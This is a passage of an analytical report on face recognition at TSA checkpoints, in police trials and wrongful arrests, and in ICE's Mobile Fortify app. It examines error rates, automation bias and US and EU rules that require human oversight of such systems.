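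The board's staff had much less evidence on accuracy. TSA doesn't keep the operational counts that would show how well its identity checks work, and the error rate of officers' manual checks is unknown, so there is no baseline for a claim that face recognition improves security. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), GAO had reached a similar conclusion about face recognition more widely in 2024, finding better accuracy in laboratories but little rigorous study in the field.

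TSA deletes travellers' photographs after a match, except in limited tests. This protects privacy but prevents auditors from rechecking past matches. The agency could still learn a good deal from a log without photographs that recorded the machine's result and score for each traveller, the officer's decision and how long the officer took. If officers at one airport cleared every non-match within two seconds, for instance, a supervisor would have good reason to ask whether they were checking at all.

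Even a complete log would not show a false match that nobody noticed. To find those errors, an agency has to send in people whose true identities it knows, and the board's staff recommended testing both officers and machines against impostors. Pekoske had already told an industry conference that "the effectiveness in our own testing for biometrics is higher" than for a visual check, according to Defense Daily's *Biometrics Demonstrating Advantage in Operational Evaluation, Pekoske Says*. He may well be right, because people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces. But outsiders can't judge the size of the advantage without an error rate for the visual check, which the board's staff could not find. If TSA has since made the recommended comparison, it has not published the results.

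Such a test would have to be fairly large. If *n* impostors try to get through and none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate for similar impostors is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than 1% get through therefore takes about 300 attempts, with every impostor stopped. Showing that the rate is as low as the 0.17% false match rate DHS measured for the podium device in 2020 would take about 1,800.

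Testing officers takes fewer attempts than testing machines, because officers make more mistakes. If officers wrongly accepted 14% of impostors, as passport officers in Sydney did, 200 attempts would usually be enough to measure the rate to within about five percentage points. A covert test of realistic size could therefore show whether officers are the weak point of the identity check. A laboratory is a better place to measure a very low machine error rate, because an agency can compare thousands of pairs of faces there in minutes.

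The board's staff also found that DHS's chief privacy officer had not carried out the compliance review that a DHS directive required for the programme, according to *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC quotes the staff as finding that TSA had neither disclosed a schedule for such reviews nor committed to sharing the results with oversight bodies. The staff's recommendations included independent public audits and tests of accuracy across demographic groups before TSA deploys a device, according to Bureaucracy Times.

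### What a count of caught impostors leaves out

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which matches faces at the border, reported catching about 2,100 impostors among 697 million travellers, or roughly 1 in 330,000. The border check therefore stops some impostors, but we can't tell what share because nobody knows how many got through.

The detection rate is the number caught divided by the number caught plus the number missed. All of the following situations would produce the same count:

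| Share of impostors caught | Impostors who came | Impostors missed | Impostors per million travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,121 | 21 | 3 |
| 50% | 4,200 | 2,100 | 6 |
| 10% | 21,000 | 18,900 | 30 |
| 1% | 210,000 | 207,900 | 301 |

The count alone doesn't rule out the last row, unlikely as it may seem. A newer total, however large, would have the same gap. If the yearly number of caught impostors doubled, CBP might have become better at catching them, or twice as many might have come.

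The count doesn't isolate the machine's contribution either. Officers may have noticed that something was wrong in some cases before looking at the match result, and they would have caught some of the other impostors without the machine. If officers working alone would have caught 86% of these impostors, the rate in the Sydney experiment, they would have stopped about 1,800 of the 2,100, and the machine would account for about 300. That rate may be wrong for border officers, but a comparison of this kind is needed before attributing the catches to face recognition.

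Finally, the count leaves out false alerts. If the machine had wrongly flagged 1% of genuine travellers, only about 1 in 3,300 alerts would have been correct. If it had wrongly flagged 0.1%, about 1 in 330 would have been correct.

Biometric Update's *Facial recognition audit shows U.S. Customs has some privacy and notification work* describes a 16-month audit from 2020 in which GAO recommended that CBP set up alerts for when the face matching of departing travellers fell below its performance thresholds. Such an alert can quickly reveal a badly placed camera, because the system will match a smaller share of travellers. It does not help against false matches, because the system counts them as successes.

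### The Inspector General's test of face matching

Twelve US senators asked the DHS Inspector General in November 2024 to examine TSA's use of face recognition. They complained that TSA had not given Congress evidence that the technology was needed "to catch fraudulent documents, decrease wait times at security checkpoints, or stop terrorists" (quoted in Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025, *Comply to Fly?*). The Inspector General's office replied in January 2025 that it had considered their concerns while planning its work (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2025). By early February it had started an audit (Bielby, 2025, *US Inspector General to audit TSA's use of facial recognition technology*).

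The audit report, OIG-26-27, came out on 15 September 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, a small news site openly critical of the programme, the auditors ran covert tests at checkpoints to see whether TSA's face recognition and identification technology catches fraudulent IDs and people of interest to the authorities. This part of the audit produced three findings and six recommendations. TSA accepted five recommendations and rejected one, and two of the six remained open and unresolved.

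This part of the audit comes closest to the test that the oversight board's staff had asked for, but the public can't learn much from it. The Inspector General's summary describes further details as "classified or otherwise not available for public release". The six recommendations imply that the auditors wanted changes, but they don't show how serious the problems were. TSA may have rejected the sixth because it disputed the problem or because it preferred another solution.

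The public also can't tell which part of the check the recommendations concern. If a forged document carries its bearer's own photograph, a correct face match won't reveal the forgery, so the document reader or the officer has to catch it. Recognising a person of interest depends on the watch list and the booking data. Detection rates for forged documents and persons of interest are therefore not evidence of whether the face comparison itself can be trusted.

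TSA has a case for keeping the results from the public, as it does with the detection rates of bag scanners. It could still tell its officers which kinds of output had proved unreliable, but it is not publicly known whether it has done so.

The unclassified part of the audit concerns privacy. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quotes the summary as describing a "significant weakness" in the protection of passenger data. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the supplier of the podium device could access and extract images of passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge.

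The supplier had this access while it fixed faults and improved the software, according to Bureaucracy Times. TSA had no policy for such access and no log of when data left the system, and it could not confirm that the supplier had deleted the data it took. The auditors found no problems with TSA's routine deletion of data. TSA accepted all three recommendations on the supplier's access, but one was still open.

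This finding confirms that the software on working devices changes over time, and that TSA did not fully know what its supplier was doing with them. It does not directly show how often the device is right. Whether an officer has good reason to trust a match depends partly on whether the agency knows which version the device is running and how well it performs.

### Travellers who decline the camera

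TSA presents the manual check as a full alternative to the camera. To see whether this holds in practice, the Algorithmic Justice League surveyed travellers about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and early June 2025. Buolamwini and colleagues found that 99% of respondents reported no spoken notice about opting out, and nearly three in four reported no notice about the face scans. Many travellers experienced the scan as compulsory, and some who tried to decline it met with hostility from officers.

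The group distributed the survey through its website, social media and newsletters, in a campaign that also told travellers about their right to opt out. The people it reached probably objected to the cameras more than most travellers do.

Self-selection weakens some of the results much more than others. Suppose officers had told 20% of all travellers that they could opt out. For only 1% of respondents to report this, travellers who had not been told would have to be about 25 times as likely to answer the survey as those who had. Self-selection could hardly produce so large a difference, so officers probably mention the option very rarely. That need not break any rule if TSA relies on signs, but a traveller who misses the sign is unlikely to learn of the option.

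The survey's reports of hostility are good evidence that such encounters happen but poor evidence of how often, because objectors whom officers treat badly may be much more likely to write to a campaign than those treated politely. The same applies to the 97 complaints mentioning face recognition that the oversight board's staff found among those travellers sent to TSA between May 2023 and February 2024. Buolamwini and colleagues point out that TSA's complaint system has no category for the technology, and many people who are annoyed never complain.

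An agency could measure how objectors are treated by sending undercover testers to randomly selected checkpoints and having them decline the photograph. The testers could record whether the officer agreed, how long the check took and whether they kept their place in the queue. The agency could then estimate how often objectors are refused, delayed or sent back in the queue, which it could not do from a survey of volunteers.

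For the manual alternative to work, officers must match faces correctly without the machine as well as treat travellers well. The survey couldn't measure their accuracy because it asked travellers about their experience, and a genuine traveller can't tell whether the officer would have noticed an impostor. Any adult may decline the camera, so the security of the identity check depends partly on the unknown error rate of manual checks, even at airports where the face algorithm is nearly perfect.

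## What observers and case reports show about officers at work

On 15 August 2024, a traveller at Tampa International Airport put a driving licence into a CAT-2 unit, which reported that the traveller's face did not match the photograph on the licence. The officer, Justin Causby, inspected the licence and boarding pass by hand and quickly concluded that they belonged to someone else. He told a supervisor, who called the airport police. They investigated and arrested the traveller. TSA (2024) presented the arrest as a success for both the machine and the officer's "keen eye".

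Causby took the mismatch as a reason to look more closely, not as another false alarm or as proof, and he could check it against the traveller, the licence and the boarding pass in front of him. We can't tell from one case whether he would have caught the impostor without the alert, or how many false alerts he had dealt with that week. An agency is also unlikely to announce that an officer let an impostor through. To learn how officers ordinarily respond to a machine, researchers have to watch them at work, including when an alert leads to no finding.

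### Forty-two alerts in London

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes six police operations that researchers watched from beginning to end between June 2018 and February 2019. The police were testing live face recognition, in which cameras film people walking past and software compares each face with a watchlist, in this case of between about 300 and 2,400 people. This is one-to-many matching, and the alarm is triggered by a match rather than by a mismatch, as it is at a podium.

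When a similarity score reached 0.55, the system sent an alert to officers in a control van, who compared the two images and decided whether the match was credible. If they thought so, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street. Those officers stopped the person and checked their identity, usually from a document and otherwise with a mobile fingerprint scanner. The 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse ended like this:

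| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Officers acted on 26 alerts, and 14 of the 22 people they managed to stop were not the person on the watchlist. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate and that the Metropolitan Police had attacked the findings. That figure counts all 20 unchecked alerts as wrong, but some may have been right, so the share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 19% to 67%. It is probably closer to 19%, because some of the rejected matches were plainly wrong, including two between faces of different sexes.

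The software is now about eight years old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current systems, but the officers' behaviour is of more lasting interest. They acted on the first seven alerts in the analysis, and six of those were wrong. Each time they managed to check someone's identity, they soon learned whether the match was right. An officer first rejected a match midway through the third operation, because the woman on the watchlist was much older than the person on camera. From then on, officers rejected 16 of 35 alerts. Fussey and Murray describe growing confidence among the operators, although the locations and the size of the watchlists changed over the same period.

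Correct matches tended to have higher similarity scores than wrong ones. Fussey and Murray list the scores for the last four operations, in which officers checked 17 people. All six people with a score above 0.60 were correct matches, but only two of the eleven with a score of 0.60 or less were. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine mistaken stops in those operations but missed two of the eight correct matches. With so few cases, the split may be cleaner than it would be in a larger sample.

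In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes combined the London observations with a separate study of South Wales Police. Operators in both forces paid attention to the scores, although South Wales had trained its operators to ignore them and concentrate on the faces. Operators often read high scores aloud, and in London a high score several times tipped the decision towards stopping someone. Ignoring the scores would keep operators' judgement more independent, but going by the London figures, it would also have discarded useful evidence. A force can instead raise the score threshold, which uses the same evidence without asking operators to weigh it. South Wales raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.59.

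### How the human check weakened

At every briefing the researchers attended in London, officers were told that an alert was never enough to establish identity, but some of the briefings also undercut this message. In June 2018 an officer described the system as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", and a month later another said it was very accurate "despite misinformation". They said this at the first two operations, where every match officers checked was wrong.

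Procedure also encouraged officers to accept alerts. When the officers in the van disagreed about a match, they settled it by stopping the person. Sometimes they radioed a description while still deciding whether the match was credible, so that their colleagues wouldn't lose sight of the person. In every such case officers then tried to stop the person, even if those in the van decided against the match. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

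For the last two operations, in the east London district of Romford, street officers had phones that were partly meant to provide a second check. The phones received each alert at the same time as the van, along with lower-scoring candidates that the main system had filtered out. At the final operation, street officers made the deciding call on at least five stops. Two of those matches were right. The other three were wrong, and according to Fussey and Murray, the team in the van had already rejected them. Street officers never refused a stop that the team wanted, but they often stopped people the team had decided against stopping.

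A second check reduces false alarms only if both officers have to agree. Suppose each officer would accept 30% of wrong matches and they err independently. If both must accept a match before a stop, 9% of wrong matches lead to a stop. If either officer can order the stop, 51% do. The looser rule catches more wanted people, and one of the two correct stops was of someone whose match officers in the van had rejected. A police force might reasonably accept extra wrong stops to find a violent offender, but it can't then count the second officer as a protection for passers-by.

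Lack of time had a similar effect. At one alert in Soho the radio and tablets had failed, so an officer jumped out of the van and ran after the man across Leicester Square. Closer inspection showed that the photographs were of different people, since only the man on the watchlist had moles and their eyes were different colours. Another time, an officer left the van to stop someone while colleagues were concluding from the age difference that the match was probably wrong. The match was correct, and the police arrested him. One such outcome isn't enough to judge whether leaving early was a good decision. Fussey and Murray note that every other alert that day had been wrong or had looked wrong to the officers.

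Boredom may also matter. Operators spent long days watching camera feeds on which very little happened, and Fussey and colleagues suggest that the rare alerts were a relief because they gave operators something to do. The researchers did not measure boredom or its effect on decisions.

Operators in South Wales rejected most of the system's alerts, which shows that deference isn't inevitable. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the system produced 2,632 alerts, largely because many watchlist photographs were poor, and operators judged only 78 (3%) credible. In the force's other operations up to March 2018, they accepted 80 of 268 alerts (30%). One operator came to distrust the system because his van was getting no correct alerts, although colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests with the same technology that day. He was judging it by the few results he had seen, as most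 officers must if nobody tells them how it is performing elsewhere.

Following an alert was the easy choice for the London police, because it meant action after hours of tedium. Airport officers may respond differently, because an officer at a podium who follows an alert holds up the queue. At airports, as in London, time pressure, briefings and rules for settling disagreements can probably determine how useful a human check is.

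### Arrests after a database search

Police detectives also use face recognition after a crime. They submit a still from a security camera, and the software searches a large collection of mugshots, licence photographs or internet pictures for similar faces. In a one-to-one check, an impostor gets a false match only by resembling one particular person, whereas a search picks the most similar faces from what may be millions. If the culprit isn't in the collection, the top result is an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

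This makes a detective's confirmation by eye much less useful. Suppose the software's best candidate has a 10% chance of being the culprit, and the detective is as accurate as the passport officers in Sydney, who accepted 94% of genuine photographs and 14% of lookalikes. If the detective judges that the faces match, the chance rises only to 43%. If a wrong candidate would look enough like the culprit to fool the detective half the time, the chance rises only to 17%.

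In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over watches stolen from a shop, the first widely reported wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States. A facial recognition search using a still from the shop's video had returned his old licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. The police took this as confirmation, but she was comparing much the same images as the software and could be misled by the same resemblance. They hadn't asked Williams where he was at the time of the theft.

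In Kimberlee Williams's case, the detective confirmed the face recognition match himself. Police in Oklahoma arrested her in June 2021 for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited, and she spent six months in jail, according to *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, a summary by the ACLU, the civil liberties group pursuing her complaints. Face recognition had flagged her as a possible match for a woman on a bank's security camera. ACLU of Maryland says the detective compared the suspect's picture with an older photograph of Williams and told the magistrate that she had been "identified", without mentioning the face search. The magistrate therefore couldn't have known that the software had selected Williams because of the resemblance the detective described.

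Robert Dillon's case shows how a match score can mislead. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, suspected him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* reports that a detective noted a "93% match" from a search system used across the state. That number measures how similar the two images are, not the probability that Dillon was the man. If 1 innocent person in 100,000 would score as high as he did, a collection of 10 million people would contain about a hundred of them.

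The police also had evidence against the match. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, and the match was the key evidence they used against his alibi. A search of licence-plate cameras found no trace of his car near the restaurant, ACLU of Florida reports. That proves little by itself, since he could have travelled another way, but together with the distance it was a good reason to check where he had been before asking for a warrant. The department's policy described facial recognition results as investigative leads but, according to the lawsuit, gave officers no clear rules for checking them.

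Prosecutors have since cleared Dillon, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses the police of letting an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation". No court has ruled on these claims, or on those in Angela Lipps's suit against the city of Fargo, North Dakota. US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports her allegation that the Fargo police used the facial recognition match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating evidence. If she is right, the failure again came at the step after the search.

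The harm can outlast the criminal case. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man, called Nick, whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office wrongly arrested. The case cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. After a judge ordered a police report expunged, the report still existed.

Nobody knows how often such arrests happen. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* calls Kimberlee Williams the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested this way. Police presumably run far more searches than that, but the list includes only people who discovered that a face search was involved and could show that they were innocent. When detectives leave the search out of a warrant application, the defendant may never learn of it. Some innocent people may also have pleaded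 guilty. Even a complete list of wrongful arrests wouldn't give us an error rate, because we don't know how many searches led police to the right person or to nobody.

### A court's view of an uncorroborated match

The case of Alain Vizcay Osorio has gone further in court. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, was looking for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque in August 2024. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter that draws on the lawsuit, reports that the software returned two men. One was Osorio, who lived in Nebraska and whose old booking photograph was in the database. The other appeared in a Facebook profile. According to the suit, the two men looked very different.

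If that is accurate, the detective could have told from the output alone that at least one of the matches was wrong, because the suspect could not be both men. He needed other evidence to choose between them. He chose Osorio, and police jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. At this stage the detective does not have qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. The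 detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether Osorio's account is true.

The Florence police, like the police in Jacksonville Beach, already had a policy that a match was only a lead. But the detective could reach the arrest stage without showing anyone what else he had found.

### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers have worked under nearly the opposite instruction. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers can use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph someone on the street and search for their identity. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. Thompson, quoted by Common Dreams, said an officer may then ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate.

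ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, sends the photograph to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, according to a DHS privacy analysis described in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The app has access to more than 200 million images, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. TSA uses the same service for Touchless ID, but with a much smaller gallery.

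If the chance of a false match with any one image were one in a million, a search of 200 million images would produce about 200 false matches on average. To keep the chance of any false match below 1%, the rate per image would have to be about 1 in 20 billion. The real system may narrow the search first, but a good result for Touchless ID is no evidence that a street search with the same service is equally reliable.

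After a match, the officer can see a name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status. This information can be wrong in two independent ways. The face may not belong to the person named, or the government's record of that person may be incorrect. Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, warns that the databases may contain errors. In the London trials, the record was wrong for one man in Romford. He was correctly matched, with a high score of 0.69, but the courts had already dealt with his case and he was no longer wanted.

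According to the privacy analysis, if the face search finds no match, an ICE officer can use the phone to take fingerprints, which are a stronger check. If officers take fingerprints only then, they can't use them to catch a false match. The London police used fingerprints to test matches, so they could discover that they had stopped the wrong person.

The app is known to have misidentified at least one person. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, based on a CBP official's testimony, that officers in Oregon used the app in 2025 on a woman they had detained and that it returned two different names, both wrong. As with the two men in Osorio's case, the officers could see that something was wrong without a birth certificate, because the app had given one woman two identities. If they had run only one search, they would have seen a single name and no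 contradiction, and under a rule that treats each match as definitive, they would have had to accept it.

The misidentification of one woman disproves the claim that a match is definitive, though a single case can't establish the app's error rate. Even a very accurate app would sometimes be wrong about a citizen, and a birth certificate is one of the few things that person could use to prove the mistake.

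The courts may not soon settle how much weight an officer may give to a match. In September 2026 a federal judge in Oregon was considering whether ICE had violated an order on warrantless arrests. The judge had to decide whether the arrests were lawful, which need not involve deciding how much a match should count. *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests* (OPB, 2026) reports that an ICE officer told the court he had written false information in one arrest report. His admission matters to anyone who hopes to learn from written reports how officers use the app.

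More officers are getting this kind of tool. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported in June that ICE planned to give possibly more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status by scanning a face. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, found that some local police already had it. On the same day, officers in a department with a policy like Florence's could have to treat a match as a lead in a fraud investigation and, if they adopted ICE's position, as conclusive in an immigration check.

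## Rules that require a human decision

Whether an officer may act on a match alone depends on the rules of the agency and the country. Most rules on government AI require some human oversight, and their drafters seem to have assumed that the person overseeing the system can tell when it is wrong. The experiments cast doubt on this assumption for face matching, which is a reason to compare what the rules require with what officers can do in the few seconds they have.

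### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The main US rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known by its number, M-25-21. It is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. It tells agencies to treat AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train and assess the staff who use it, and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

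The memorandum sets no standard for how well the officer must perform. Training alone may achieve little. Nearly all the Sydney passport officers had taken a course in comparing faces, yet they did no better than students. Assessing officers is more promising, because an agency could test them on pairs of faces whose identities it knows. The impact assessment must also compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. For the podium check, that process is officers matching faces by eye, and nobody knows how often they are wrong. But the agency may support its comparison with "qualitative analysis" instead of measurements.

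An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these duties by finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. Since the memorandum creates no rights for the public, a traveller could not rely on it to challenge a decision.

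### When a human reviewer means fewer safeguards

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards or stop using the system. In January, DHS listed 51 active uses of AI as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It listed another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", in most cases because it considered the AI to play a supporting role. Mobile Fortify was on the high-impact list, but ICE had not yet finished its impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

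DHS posted an update to its AI inventory in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had filled in most of the missing information on safeguards. The update moved only one use up to high-impact, a TSA screening tool called Answer Engine that went live in June, so it did not add TSA's podium device, the CAT-2, to that group. DHS marked an appeal process for Answer Engine as "not applicable", although a policy lawyer told FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

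The memorandum gives officials considerable discretion in classifying checkpoint systems. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes one-to-many biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, which could describe Touchless ID. It includes other biometric identification and weapons detection only "in law enforcement contexts", and officials could argue over whether a security checkpoint is one. Even for a use on the list, the agency can decide that the output is not a principal basis for any decision.

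Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this a loophole, because DHS can point to the person who made the final decision, however much the AI shaped it. Her example is a surveillance tower that alerts border agents when it detects a person. DHS says the tower "merely alerts", but agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. According to Just Security, DHS used similar reasoning under the previous administration's rules when it classed some systems as not affecting rights because a human reviewed the output.

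People can still judge independently after seeing an output, although Froude suggests they cannot. Volunteers in the face-matching experiments rejected many outputs, including correct ones. But the influence of outputs on officers' decisions can be measured. If officers stopped 1 in 1,000 genuine travellers after a match and 300 in 1,000 after a non-match, and the two groups looked equally like their photographs, the output would explain nearly all of the difference. DHS could then hardly deny that it was a principal basis for the stops.

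The memorandum says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If an agency avoids the high-impact label by citing its human reviewers, it also avoids the duty to train and assess them, so no one is required to check whether their review works.

### A missing directive and a stalled bill

In September 2023, DHS also issued its own rule on face recognition, Directive 026-11, which barred officers from using the technology as the sole basis for civil enforcement and set up a process for approving each use. The directive was still on the department's website on 14 February 2025 but disappeared soon afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. DHS now labels the page "archived content".

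Taking a directive off a website does not by itself repeal it, so the directive's legal standing is unclear. If it is still in force, ICE's reported position that a match is "definitive" is hard to reconcile with it. An officer or traveller who looks for the department's rule will find a page marked as out of date.

A bipartisan group of senators introduced the Traveler Privacy Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would guarantee travellers the right to decline face recognition and stop TSA from making it mandatory, according to EPIC (2025), which supports it. The Senate Commerce Committee was due to consider the bill on 30 July 2025 but withdrew it that morning. The airport executives' association, AAAE, and others in the industry had asked for a delay, according to AAAE's *Facial Recognition Bill Pulled from Senate Commerce Business Meeting* (2025). Republican sources privately attributed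 the withdrawal in large part to TSA itself, according to Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed*.

LegiScan's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as pending in committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In September 2026, Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a broader House bill that would ban federal agencies from using face recognition, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

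Both bills would make officers' unaided face matching more important, since even a right to opt out lets an impostor avoid the algorithm. Lawmakers may reasonably accept that risk to protect privacy, but they would have a stronger case if TSA had to measure how well officers match faces by eye.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out in more detail what the person must be able to do. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

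An agency can easily give officers a button and permission to override the system, but it is much harder for officers to know when they should. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the agency would still have to use its own base rates to work out how often each verdict is right, and explain this to officers.

Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. Wrong labels misled the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study despite a warning. In most of the face-matching experiments, people lost more accuracy by overruling correct verdicts than by accepting wrong ones. Training that warns officers only about relying too much on the machine could lead them to overrule even more correct verdicts.

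The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second confirmation adds more when the two judgements are independent. In the police search described earlier, the software's candidate had a 10% chance of being the culprit, and one detective's confirmation raised it to 43%. If a second, equally accurate detective independently confirms the match, the chance rises to 83%. If both detectives always mistake the same lookalikes for the culprit, it stays at 43%. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more correct matches, since two independent detectives would both accept about 88% of them, compared with 94% for one.

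The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities are most likely to use remote identification in these fields, so the exception could remove much of the rule's protection.

Ordinary passport gates fall outside Article 14 for a different reason. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes biometric verification used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, and its border-control category also excludes the verification of travel documents. According to the Act's preamble, one-to-one verification is likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with scanning many people without their involvement. That is fair as a judgement about privacy, but it doesn't cover the security risk of letting an impostor through. A system like Touchless ID might also fall outside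 the two-person rule, even though it searches a gallery, because passengers enrol and step up to the camera themselves.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to airport security equipment, including baggage software. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for approving and using that equipment under aviation security law. Alarm-only screening therefore falls under those rules.

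None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, which include remote identification and border control. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

### The ruling on passenger records

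A European court has already required human review in a related area, the screening of airline passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passengers' booking records to national authorities, which compare them automatically with databases and with profiles of suspicious travel. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Staff must individually review every automated hit before the authorities act on it, and the authorities must give the result of that review priority over the automated result.

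The Court had evidence that this review mattered. In 2018 and 2019, at least five of every six people the automated processing picked out were false positives. A reviewer who gets one real hit in six is much more likely to stay attentive than an officer who gets one real alert in 500. Reviewers of booking records can also look up further information, and they don't have a queue in front of them.

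The Court also required countries to give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a hit is justified, and required reviewers to keep records that others can check. It ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own assessment criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that if nobody can explain why a program picked someone out, that person may have no effective way to challenge the result.

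The judgment concerns booking records, so it doesn't require anyone to re-examine a face match at a gate. It protects people against false alarms but not against threats the machine misses, because it doesn't require staff to look at the records of passengers who produce no hit.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by machines, some stress that the person is free to disagree with the algorithm, and some require the person's involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies can fail to help and can also do harm.

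He notes that governments use algorithms in serious decisions even though the algorithms make mistakes, and that they offer human oversight as the safeguard. This describes TSA's podium check fairly well, since the agency stresses that the technology assists its officers, but not the e-gates, where a match opens the barrier without an officer.

Green next argues that human oversight can justify using a flawed algorithm only if people can notice the algorithm's mistakes and correct them without adding too many of their own. This is hard to dispute if the officer is there only to correct the algorithm.

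He then argues from experiments that people can't reliably do this. The face-matching studies largely support him. People using a good algorithm usually did worse than the algorithm alone, even when its mistakes were on easy pairs. The baggage studies support him less, because when the software missed bombs with visible parts, screeners found many of them. The verdict also depends on what the team of officer and software is compared with. An officer with a good face algorithm may be poor at correcting it and still catch more impostors than an officer without one.

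Green concludes from this that oversight rules legitimise systems that lack the protection they are supposed to have. Officials and suppliers can reassure the public that a person is in charge, and blame that person when something goes wrong. DHS's inventory is good evidence for part of this, because the department has used human review as a reason to treat systems as less risky. But to show that the rules cause harm, one would also have to show that without them agencies would have dropped or improved the systems, rather than automating the decisions.

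Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and approve or reject it before the agency adopts the system.

### What officers add besides accuracy

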